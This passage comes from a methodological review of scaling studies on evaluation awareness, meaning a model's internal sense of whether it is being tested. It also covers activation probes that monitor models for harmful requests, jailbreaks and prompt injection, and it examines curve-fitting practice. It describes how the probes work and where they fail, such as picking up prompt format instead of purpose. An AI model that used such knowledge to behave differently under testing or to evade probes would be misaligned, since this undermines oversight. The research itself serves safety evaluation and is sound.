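One of the smallest models has the highest peak AUROC, and one of the largest has the lowest. Manek concludes that the results do not support a simple universal power law, and that the earlier team missed this because it typically tested only one or two sizes per family. That is true of Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, but the team tested five sizes of Gemma 3. It also tested several sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found no increase with size. The Qwen results are therefore consistent across the two studies, and the dispute is over whether to count them.

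### How much of the Qwen pattern is noise

Subtracting 0.5 from the Qwen 2.5 scores puts them on the earlier study's scale and gives distances of 0.211, 0.291, 0.292, 0.190, 0.254 and 0.230. The larger model has the larger distance in 7 of the 15 possible pairs. A power law fitted to the six points has a slope of −0.01 on logarithmic axes and an R² of 0.01, so size accounts for almost none of the variation. Even without the 7B model, which has the smallest distance, the slope is almost exactly zero.

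However, six points do not determine the slope well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.15. At the upper end, a tenfold increase in size would raise the distance by 40%, so a modest upward trend with a lot of scatter is still possible. A predictable upward trend is much harder to defend, because the models lie too far from any upward trend line.

The models' scores would vary somewhat even if the models were equally aware, because the 400 prompts are a sample. With 200 prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUROC in this range is about 0.025. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.035 if their errors are independent.

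| Change in size | Change in AUROC | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | +0.080 | 2.3 |
| 1.5B to 3B | +0.001 | 0.0 |
| 3B to 7B | −0.102 | 2.9 |
| 7B to 14B | +0.064 | 1.8 |
| 14B to 32B | −0.024 | 0.7 |

The drop from 3B to 7B is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The recovery at 14B is less certain, and the 14B and 32B models are indistinguishable. If all six models had the same true AUROC, a spread this wide would occur only about 1% of the time. It is therefore reasonable for Manek to call the first rise and the fall after it "non-monotonic", but the second rise could be noise.

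These errors account only for the choice of prompts, not for chance differences between training runs. The 7B model also has fewer layers than the 3B model, so the drop may reflect its design.

Gemma 2 shows a clearer trend in the wrong direction. The fall from 2B to 27B is about 4.6 standard errors. A falling power law with an exponent of 0.41 fits the three distances with an R² of 0.97, although three points are a weak test. Google distilled the two smaller models but not the largest, so size may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, Gemma 2 can't fit the same rising curve as the four families in the first study.

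### The layer with the best score

Manek puts more weight on the position of the best layer, which in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 moves from late in the network in smaller models to early in larger ones. Manek suggests that small models may rely on local cues that take much processing to become separable, while large models may represent the context more abstractly and earlier in the network.

This summary makes the shift look more regular than it is. Qwen 2.5 0.5B peaks a third of the way through its layers, while the 1.5B and 3B models peak late. In Gemma 2, the best layer moves later from 2B to 9B, and the only evidence for an early peak is one model, which peaks at a relative depth of 0.304. Manek acknowledges that 0.5B is an exception and that the shift in Qwen happens somewhere in the large gap between 7B and 14B.

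The very early peaks also suggest a simpler explanation. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 means the first layer. Manek describes reading the activations at the input to each layer, and the input to the first layer is the embedding of each token, before the model has combined it with other tokens. If that description is exact, the best score for the 14B model depends only on which tokens a prompt contains, not on their order or meaning in context. The weights would also carry little information, because the two prompts in a training pair differ at the answer token only in the letter, so v would be the difference between the embeddings of "A" and "B". An AUROC of 0.754 from such a direction would reflect vocabulary or formatting rather than an abstract representation of being tested.

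Choosing the best layer matters for the same reason. Sampling error alone creates little of the signal. If the layers had no signal and were independent, the best of 24 would score about 0.56 and the best of 64 about 0.57. But prompts for tests and for real use differ in length, wording and layout, and a model with more layers is more likely to have one that happens to track such a difference. Gemma 2 27B's peak of 0.586 is about the same as the 0.584 that Nguyen and colleagues got from prompt length alone. A fairer procedure would choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

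### Asking the models directly

Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with model size when the models are asked directly. In Qwen 2.5, it falls from 56.0% to 47.5% over the three smallest sizes, and the three largest score about 59% to 62%. With 400 prompts, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 1.5B and 3B models are at chance. In Gemma 2, accuracy falls from 77.0% to 50.7%.

The two measures disagree most where the Qwen probe score changes most. Between 3B and 7B, the peak AUROC drops by 0.10 while accuracy rises by 11.5 points. Across the six Qwen models, the correlation between the two measures is −0.73, although six models are too few to rule out chance. In Gemma 2, the two measures fall together. A forecast of one measure is therefore a poor guide to the other, and behaviour matters more for whether a model might act differently in a test.

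Manek reports that the probes' AUROC generally exceeds the models' accuracy, and takes this as a sign that models represent more than they express. But AUROC and accuracy are not directly comparable. If the probe's outputs for the two kinds of prompt form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%. After that conversion, the probe still does better for most of the models, but Gemma 2 2B does better when asked. Manek also used only one wording of the question, and Llama 3.2 1B gave no usable label for 40% of the prompts.

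### Was Qwen contaminated?

According to Manek, the evidence for excluding Qwen concerned mathematics benchmarks, not SAD, so Manek ran two checks on SAD itself. In one, each model had to complete questions after seeing the first 60% of each. ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a completion follows the original text, should be high if the model has memorised the question. Over 50 questions, the scores ranged only from 0.114 to 0.158, with no clear gap between Qwen and the other families.

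The other check divided a model's perplexity on 100 of the SAD prompts by its perplexity on 100 similar items from another part of the dataset. A ratio below 1 would suggest that the test prompts were unusually familiar to the model.

| Family | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.18–2.05 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.88–2.18 |
| Gemma 2 | 3.10–6.31 |

All the ratios are above 1, which Manek counts against contamination. This is weaker evidence than the completion test, because the comparison items might be easier to predict, in which case a contaminated model could still have a ratio above 1. Contamination would lower the ratios, and Qwen's are mostly the lowest, though differences in tokens and training between families could produce the same gap. Some comparison items also share text with the test prompts.

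The checks make word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but as Manek notes, they do not rule out wider exposure to writing about AI tests. To explain the drop at 7B, that kind of contamination would have to affect some sizes much more than others, even though all the sizes share a pretraining dataset. Possible contamination is therefore a weak reason to exclude Qwen 2.5 from a scaling study.

### Partial replications

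Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They built probes with the same method and tested them on a subset of the SAD prompts. Several of their model families overlap with those in the two studies, but none of their probe results cover Qwen 2.5 or the 27B Gemma models.

| Family and version | Peak AUROC, from smallest to largest |
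|---|---|
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned (1B, 4B, 12B) | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Gemma 3, pretrained (1B, 4B, 12B) | 0.76, 0.77, 0.70 |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned (2B, 9B) | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Gemma 2, pretrained (2B, 9B) | 0.67, 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2, instruction-tuned (1B, 3B) | 0.86, 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2, pretrained (1B, 3B) | 0.77, 0.76 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73, 0.68 |
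| Qwen3, reasoning on (same sizes) | 0.73, 0.70, 0.73, 0.78, 0.70 |

The results partly support both sides. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models improve with size, as Chaudhary and colleagues reported, and the best layers at 4B and 12B match those Singh and Chaudhary found. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models reproduce Manek's sharp fall almost exactly. Qwen3 shows no consistent trend over five sizes, which is further evidence against a single rising curve for all families. But the decline Manek found from Gemma 2 2B to 9B does not recur in either version.

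The Qwen3 rows also show roughly how fragile the scores are. Each pair of numbers comes from the same model with reasoning on or off. At 1.7B and 8B, that switch changed the peak AUROC by about 0.05, in opposite directions, which is about half the drop from 3B to 7B in Qwen 2.5. The best layer was even less stable, moving from layer 33 to layer 6 in the 14B model. The late-to-early shift is not general, since with reasoning off, the largest Qwen3 model peaks late and the 4B model peaks early.

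Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 models to judge whether 500 conversations came from tests. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. These scores had no significant correlation with the probe scores (−0.11). So larger models may be slightly better at recognising tests when asked, but the claimed power law describes a different quantity.

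### What the probe score measures

The original study and Manek's also treat scores below 0.5 differently. An AUROC of 0.22 means the probe separates the two kinds of prompt quite well but ranks them in reverse. This can happen because the probe's weights come from only the answer token, while the score averages over every token in the prompt. Measuring distance from 0.5 counts such a layer as a strong signal, while taking the peak AUROC ignores it.

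For Phi-3 Medium, the peak of 0.73 gives a distance of 0.23, but the lowest-scoring layer gives 0.28. The model is therefore weaker than Gemma 3 4B by peak AUROC but stronger by distance. The peak also depends on which class counts as positive, which is an arbitrary choice. If Singh and Chaudhary had swapped the classes, Phi-3 Medium's peak would have been 0.78. Manek's declines might therefore be smaller on the original measure if the larger models had strongly reversed layers. Converting the published peaks, as in the calculation for Qwen 2.5, cannot recover these layers. Computing both measures from the full layer-by-layer scores and fitting each would show whether the choice of measure matters.

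A larger problem is that these probes may detect the format of a benchmark rather than evaluation itself. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When she rewrote ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probes classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. That error rate fell to 7.2% when she trained the probes on data in which format and purpose varied separately. Her original probes were trained on different examples from those in the scaling studies, so her result suggests that the studies' probes could have the same flaw but doesn't show that they do.

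Nayan and colleagues tested the shared method on prompts that separate format from purpose in the same way. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models scored 0.75 at 1B, 0.67 at 4B and 0.73 at 12B, whereas on SAD the same three models had improved steadily with size. The one rising trend that an independent team reproduced therefore disappears when the test prompts change, which makes the trend hard to attribute to a general awareness of being evaluated.

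The method may also miss information that a model does contain. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the averaged difference peaked at 0.707 on SAD, but a logistic regression probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on labelled SAD prompts scored 0.996 on held-out ones. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model separates the two kinds of prompt internally. It mostly reflects how well a direction taken from 203 questions about being tested transfers to other text, and that transfer need not change smoothly with model size. This may be one reason why Wu and Wei, whose probes learn from labelled examples, found a much smoother trend across the Qwen 2.5 family.

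## Probe error across seven sizes of one family

Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models, for example to flag harmful requests. In October 2026, Wu and Wei, of the University of Washington and Anthropic, tested whether they could predict how well such probes work from model size. Their results on Qwen 2.5 are the strongest evidence that a safety-related measurement follows a power law across many sizes of one released family. Manek found no consistent trend for evaluation awareness in the same family.

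### Twenty models and up to a million labels

Wu and Wei probed 20 pretrained models from five families, including all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes had to recognise false statements, sycophantic replies, policy violations and harmful requests. The harmful requests appeared on their own, inside a jailbreak (text that pushes a model to comply) or hidden in data that an AI agent reads. On the sycophancy task, the error measures how well a probe recognises a sycophantic reply, not how often the model gives one.

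The examples come in pairs that share every word except the ones that decide the label. For instance, the true and false versions of a statement about a man's military service differ only in whether he served in the Army or the Marine Corps. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognising the format of a prompt.

For each model and task, the researchers trained probes with ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labelled examples, and tested them on 36,000 other examples. They repeated each measurement with three random seeds, which changed the examples drawn for training. The variation across seeds reflects noise in the probes but not in pretraining.

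They compared a last-token probe, which reads one layer at the end of the prompt, with an all-layer probe, which reads every layer at every token. The results below are for the all-layer probe unless stated otherwise.

### The size law

Wu and Wei plot probe error (1 − AUROC) because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its gains shrink as a probe improves. If each doubling of model size cuts the error by 14%, it raises an AUROC of 0.80 by 0.028 but an AUROC of 0.95 by only 0.007.

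On the true-or-false task with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. The fitted law is

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant 0.15 is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and each doubling multiplies the error by 0.86. The fit has an R² of 0.94, and no model is more than 0.012 from the line.

At an error of 0.10, a miss of 0.012 is 12%, almost as large as the effect of doubling the model's size. Neighbouring sizes can therefore appear in the wrong order. Wu and Wei checked this by fitting the law to every run of neighbouring Qwen 2.5 sizes:

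| Sizes in the fit | Number of fits | Range of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.22 |

In one of the six neighbouring pairs, the larger model had the higher error. A researcher who measured only one pair could have reported anything from this reversal to a one-third drop in error each time model size doubled. The exponent became fairly stable with four sizes, which spanned a factor of about ten or more.

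Adding a floor to the power law did not improve the fit. Wu and Wei fitted two formulas with a floor, modelled on the Chinchilla and Kaplan laws. The estimated floor was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the other. A floor could still become visible in larger models.

The exponent also depends on the task. In Qwen 2.5, it ranged from 0.16 for policy violations to 0.41 for plain harmful requests. The fitted error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but sometimes only slightly. For policy violations in Gemma 4, the exponent was 0.04, so doubling the size would cut the error by less than 3%.

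### Five families, five slopes

The table gives the fits for the true-or-false task. The last column is the error that each family's law gives for an 8B model.

| Family | Sizes | Largest size ÷ smallest | Exponent | Error after doubling the size | Error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.41 | × 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.34 | × 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.22 | × 0.86 | 0.094 |
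| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.17 | × 0.89 | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.10 | × 0.93 | 0.086 |

The results are consistent with each of the five families following a power law with its own constants, but one curve cannot describe all five. At 8B, the highest fitted error among the families is nearly twice the lowest, whereas every model is within 0.018 of its own family's line.

There is much less evidence for that claim outside Qwen 2.5. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, which a power law can always fit, and Ministral-3 has only three, which barely test it. The slopes of these two families are also uncertain, and both lie within the range that Wu and Wei got from sets of consecutive Qwen 2.5 sizes covering a similar span. With the all-layer probe, only Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have slopes clearly different from that of Qwen 2.5.

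Differences in training could explain much of the variation between families. With model size fixed, the last-token probe's error for OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second.

### The label law

With fewer labels, a probe does worse than the size law predicts. Wu and Wei describe the error of a probe trained on D labels as

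E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The first term, E(N), comes from the size law and is the floor that the probe's error approaches as labels increase. This floor falls with model size, unlike the one in the Chinchilla formula, which is the same for every model. The next factor, 0.5 − E(N), is the gap between the error from guessing and the floor. The fraction is the share of this gap that remains after D labels. It is 1 with no labels and one half when D equals B/√N.

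For Qwen 2.5 on the true-or-false task, B is about 3,400. Under the formula, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs a tenth as many labels to get halfway to its error floor.

The label law fits less well than the size law. It typically missed the 70 Qwen 2.5 measurements by 0.030, and by 0.115 at most. Giving every model its own halfway point reduced the typical miss to 0.017. The square root of N, an exponent of 0.5, also came from this one family and task. When Wu and Wei estimated that exponent separately, they got 0.11 to 0.64 in the other families and 0.12 to 0.40 on the other Qwen 2.5 tasks.

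The formula's curve also had the wrong shape for two tasks, plain harmful requests and prompt injection, where error fell much more gradually as labels were added than the formula allows. Adding a constant for steepness cut the formula's typical miss from 0.040 to 0.012 on plain harmful requests and from 0.045 to 0.015 on prompt injection.

Even so, the laws were more useful than formulas borrowed from pretraining loss. Wu and Wei considered two ways to reach a target error, using more labels or using a larger model, in 45 cases where one way clearly required a smaller product of parameters and labels. Their laws correctly predicted which one in 33 cases, compared with 17 for a Chinchilla-style formula and 20 for a Kaplan-style one.

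### Predicting the next size

Wu and Wei also fitted the size law to the smallest models in a family, using at least three, and predicted the error of the next one. They made 72 predictions, covering both probes, all six tasks and the three families with at least four sizes. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. With size on a logarithmic axis, a straight line through the errors of the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

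For Qwen 2.5, the number of predictions within 0.02 rose from 7 of 12 with three sizes in the fit to 10 of 12 with six. The extra sizes probably helped, but the test also became easier, because the six-size fits predicted the 72B model, whose smaller error makes a tolerance of 0.02 more generous.

A relative tolerance avoids this problem. The size law came within 25% of the next model's measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% when we assumed the error would be the same as that of the largest model in the fit. The advantage was larger over a longer range. From the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, the law predicted the errors at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when we assumed no change from 3B.

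### The same family with irregular results

In Manek's results for evaluation awareness, the peak AUROC of Qwen 2.5 rose at first, fell sharply at 7B and then partly recovered. The two studies differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Wu and Wei | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six safety tasks | Telling a test from real use |
| Examples used to build the probe | 32 to a million | 203 pairs |
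| Test examples | 36,000 | 400 |
| Source of test examples | Same dataset as training | Different dataset |
| Models | Pretrained | Probably instruction-tuned |

The larger test set makes sampling error about a tenth as large, if the examples are independent. This explains some of the smoothness, but the drop at 7B was about three standard errors, so the small test set is unlikely to be the only cause of that drop.

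Instruction tuning alone is also an unlikely cause. Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, using the true-or-false task and up to 100,000 labels. The exponent was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the pretrained versions, and the error was lower at every size.

The number of labels could matter more. The table below shows how many labels each Qwen 2.5 model needed to get halfway to its floor on the true-or-false task. The last two columns apply the label law to the all-layer probe, using each model's own halfway point, to estimate the AUROC at the floor and with 400 labels, roughly the number of prompts in 203 pairs.

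| Size | Halfway, all-layer probe | Halfway, last-token probe | AUROC at the floor | AUROC with 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 1,788 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 395 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 3B | 975 | 127 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 99 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 14B | 846 | 65 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 63 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 72B | 243 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

With 400 labels, the AUROC falls at 7B and 32B, even though the floor improves at every size. Manek's scores fall at the same two sizes. The measured curves cross in the same places, so the dips are not just a product of the formula. Reducing the probe's error to 0.20 took 3,100 labels at 3B but 6,200 at 7B, and 2,100 at 14B but 4,700 at 32B. A study with about 3,000 labels per model would have found a non-monotonic trend in the data behind this power law.

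The matching dips may still be a coincidence. The last-token probe's halfway point falls at every step, and that probe is more like Manek's because both read a single layer. Manek's drop at 32B was also well within sampling error. Most importantly, the label law describes probes trained and tested on the same kind of example, but Manek's were trained on one kind and tested on another, so more training questions might not have improved the scores.

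### How wording changes the trend

More examples would probably not have been enough. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built evaluation-awareness probes for four instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models and scored them on the same 400 prompts. Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it was being tested and six of telling it that it was in real use. Pairing them gave 36 versions of the probe, all built from the same tasks.

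The table shows three versions that describe a test in the same way but describe real use differently. Each score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5.

| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

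Depending on the wording, the same models' scores rise steadily with size, rise and then fall, or decline. Across all 36 versions, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Correlations over four points can easily be extreme. But when Noël split the test prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, so the trends were not mostly noise from the choice of prompts.

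Noël also estimated how reliably the method compares models, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. With one wording, the estimate was 0.018. Unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models. The values differed in other families, but differences between models accounted for only a small share of the variation there too.

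The drop at 7B may not reflect the model's awareness. Noël randomly swapped the "test" and "deployment" labels within Manek's pairs, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. For the 7B model, such directions scored 0.203 or 0.220 on average, depending on the prompt format, compared with Manek's actual score of 0.190. Meaningless directions can score this well because the test prompts differ in vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993.

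These results don't establish that evaluation awareness would follow a power law if researchers measured it better. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the irregular results, and a rising trend can depend on wording as much as a falling one. The increase reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* remained after a correction for choosing the best layer, with the correlation falling only from 0.600 to 0.561, but Noël could not check the increase against meaningless directions.

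A fairer comparison would train probes on many matched pairs of test and real-use prompts, with varied wording, at all seven Qwen 2.5 sizes. Devbunova took a step towards this by retraining her probes to separate format from purpose. The retrained probes correctly classified all the conversational prompts taken from a test dataset, while the original ones classified none of them correctly. She used only one model, so her results do not show how the improved measurement changes with size.

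## Fitting the curve and testing it on a size left out

Larger test sets and better probes make each measured point more reliable, but researchers still have to fit a curve to the points and test whether it has the right shape. A family with seven sizes allows more checks than one with three, though the extra sizes help with some checks much more than others.

### What extra sizes contribute

Suppose a family really does follow a power law, and random noise moves each measured error up or down by about 10%, a standard deviation of 0.1 in its natural logarithm. This is close to the scatter around Wu and Wei's line for Qwen 2.5. The standard error of the fitted exponent is then

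SE = 0.1 / √(Σ (ln Nᵢ − m)²)

where the Nᵢ are the model sizes and m is the average of their logarithms. The sum is larger when the sizes lie further apart, so the range matters more than the number of models:

| Sizes measured | Standard error of the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.054 |
| Seven sizes evenly spaced from 2B to 27B | 0.044 |
| 0.5B and 72B only | 0.028 |
| The seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, 0.5B to 72B | 0.023 |

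The two end sizes alone do almost as well as all seven. If the fitted exponent is 0.22, the three sizes give a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.33, so halving the error could require a model 8 to 440 times larger. All seven sizes narrow this range to 14 to 53 times.

These intervals are valid only if researchers already know how large the noise is. If they must estimate it from the scatter of the same three points, the interval becomes about six times wider, too wide to show whether the error falls or rises with size. With seven points, it becomes only about 30% wider.

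The sizes in between mainly test the shape of the curve. A 6B model between the two end sizes can reveal a bend, but its gap from the line joining them has a standard error of 0.12. Seven evenly spaced sizes reduce this only to 0.10, so they are not much better at detecting a single smooth bend. But they can distinguish a bend from one bad model, because a bad model's neighbours would still lie close to the line.

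### Noise from test questions and seeds

Researchers can estimate part of the noise without training anything. If a model gets a share e of n independent questions wrong, the standard deviation of ln e is about √((1 − e)/(en)). On a test of 1,000 questions, this is 0.04 for a model with a 40% error rate and 0.09 for one with a 10% error rate. Larger models usually make fewer errors, so their points are noisier on a logarithmic axis, even on the same test.

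Ordinary least squares on logarithmic axes treats all the points as equally reliable, even though some are noisier than others. Li and colleagues advise against the method for a similar reason, which is that taking logarithms exaggerates errors at small values. They still found it very common in the papers they surveyed. Giving less weight to the noisier points reduces the problem.

Measuring noise from training takes more compute. Choshen and colleagues recommend training more sizes rather than repeating one size with several seeds, because each new model then differs in both size and seed. This makes sense for estimating a trend, but not for explaining a dip at one size. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the loss of a single run and the average loss over several seeds need not follow the same law.

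Small image classifiers are cheap enough to vary both size and seed. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 18 sizes with five seeds each on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories. They changed only the width of the networks within each of two families and fitted a plain power law to the error rate:

| Family | Sizes | Parameters | Exponent | Variation across seeds | R² |
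|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN, a plain design | 8 | 22,000 to 4.7 million | 0.156 | ± 0.002 | 0.965 |
| MobileNetV2, designed for fast use | 10 | 214,000 to 19.8 million | 0.106 | ± 0.001 | 0.914 |

Each exponent barely changed from seed to seed. However, the fits all used the same model sizes and the same formula, so their agreement does not show that the formula is right.

### Patterns in the residuals

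For ScaleCNN, the formula is wrong in a way that R² hides. The last column of the table gives the gap between the average measured error and the fitted line, as a percentage of the fitted value:

| Parameters | Measured error rate | Gap from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 58.3% | +8.7% |
| 80,000 | 43.3% | −1.2% |
| 175,000 | 37.1% | −4.3% |
| 307,000 | 33.5% | −5.7% |
| 680,000 | 30.0% | −4.5% |
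| 1.2 million | 28.2% | −1.8% |
| 2.7 million | 26.2% | +3.3% |
| 4.7 million | 24.7% | +6.5% |

The points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. Changing the seed typically moved a model's error by about 1%, so chance can't explain these gaps. The exponent between neighbouring sizes falls steadily from 0.23 for the smallest networks to 0.10 for the largest. An exponent of 0.156 summarises the whole range but is too low for the smallest networks and too high for the largest.

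MobileNetV2 scales less regularly. Over the three steps between its four smallest sizes, the exponent falls from 0.44 to 0.08, then rises to 0.23. Alnemari and colleagues saw this pattern with all five seeds, so it probably comes from the networks themselves. They suspect that certain widths create bottlenecks, but did not test this. At the large end, going from 9 million to 20 million parameters raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

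They said a power law would be unsupported if R² fell below 0.9 or if the residuals showed a systematic, non-monotonic pattern. They still call both trends approximate power laws, although the curved residuals appear to meet the second condition. The label is reasonable as a description of the average slope, but not as a basis for extrapolation. Videau and colleagues found a similar case in two dimensions, where a fit with an R² of 0.995 had saddle-shaped errors.

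### Comparing rival formulas

A curved set of residuals suggests trying another formula, but one with more constants will almost always fit more closely. The AICc, or Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples, penalises the extra constants. For a least-squares fit to n points, it is

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of estimated constants, including the size of the noise. Lower values are better, and only the difference between formulas fitted to the same data matters.

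The penalty is severe for most model families. A plain power law has a k of 3, and adding a floor makes it 4. With seven sizes, the floor adds 14 points to the penalty, so it must reduce the sum of squared residuals by 86% to be worth including. With 20 sizes, it adds about 3 points and needs a reduction of only 15%. With five sizes, the last term for the formula with a floor divides by zero, so the two formulas can't be compared.

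On the eight ScaleCNN sizes, a plain power law has an AICc of about −36. Adding a floor of about 20% lowers it to −64, which clearly justifies the extra constant. But a parabola on logarithmic axes, with as many constants as the curve with the floor, has an AICc of −62, and a difference of 2 is too small to choose between them. At 100 million parameters, the curve with the floor predicts an error rate of about 22% that is still falling, while the parabola, which reaches its lowest point at 27 million parameters, predicts about 24% and rising. As Alnemari and colleagues acknowledge, eight or ten sizes are not enough to determine the form of the curve.

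Feng and Frank were stricter in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026), deciding what would count as an adequate fit before they looked at the results. They trained language models with 14 or 92 million parameters on transcripts of speech recorded around young children or on synthetic dialogue for a two-year-old. They then fitted a power law with a floor to the loss at eight corpus sizes, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. The curve relates loss to corpus size, not model size, so the study shows how to test a curve but is not evidence about model families.

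Their main requirements were:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exponent | Between 0.05 and 1.5, with a reasonably narrow interval and the same value from different starting points |
| Rival formulas | AICc at least 2 below a log-linear form and no more than 2 above a log-quadratic one |
| Residuals | R² of at least 0.98, none beyond 2.5 standard deviations, and no more than four in a row with the same sign |
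| Sizes left out | At least 7 of 8 predicted to within two standard deviations |
| Repetition | Consistent fits from three random samples of the text |

None of the main fits passed every check. For the smaller model trained on the home recordings, R² was 0.965, the same as for ScaleCNN. The AICc, for which lower is better, was 71.9 for the power law and 58.5 for the log-linear form, a straight line against the logarithm of corpus size. The power law has one more constant, but with eight sizes the penalty for it accounts for at most about 9 of the 13.4 points, so the power law also fitted the data less closely. When Feng and Frank left out one corpus size at a time, the curve predicted no more than two of the eight within two standard deviations.

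The failed predictions are stronger evidence than the R², because a fixed R² cutoff of 0.98 would reject even some true power laws. With 10% noise, a true power law with an exponent of 0.22 would have an R² of about 0.95 across the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, and one with an exponent of 0.076 would have an R² of about 0.7.

The training settings may also have affected the curve. Feng and Frank used the same settings for all the main runs. They later compared these settings with seven alternatives in 20 combinations of text, model and corpus size, and the original settings were never the best. They therefore limit their conclusion to the models and fitting procedure they tested.

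### Mistakes in the fitting itself

Comparing formulas by AICc assumes the software has found the best constants for each one. Software can calculate these exactly for a plain power law on logarithmic axes, but not for a formula with a floor. For the second kind, the usual program starts from many guesses and adjusts each until the error stops falling, but it can stop before finding the best constants.

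This happened to the Chinchilla law. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the original runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its point. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula:

| | Published by Hoffmann and colleagues | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data | 0.28 | 0.37 |
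| Best ratio of tokens to parameters for Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, and the smaller values made the fitting program stop before it reached the best constants. A separate error came from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. This raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, which was enough to shift the residuals visibly away from zero.

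The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but the constants hardly moved from their starting values. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably had fewer than 500.

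The practical advice was more robust than the fitted constants. The refitted ratio of 20 tokens per parameter agrees with the original paper's other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later changed the analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held.

Even when the standard procedure runs as intended, it does not show how close its answer is to the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei devised a search that does show this. It divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest misfit that any curve in each box could have. If that misfit is larger than one already found, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation. On four published sets of runs, the standard method's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. More starting guesses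 did not always help. For the Llama 3 runs, 32 guesses led to a better fit than 3,125.

But a better search can't remove the ambiguity in the data. On a synthetic set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with misfits within 1% of the minimum. When extended to 300 times the largest training compute, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

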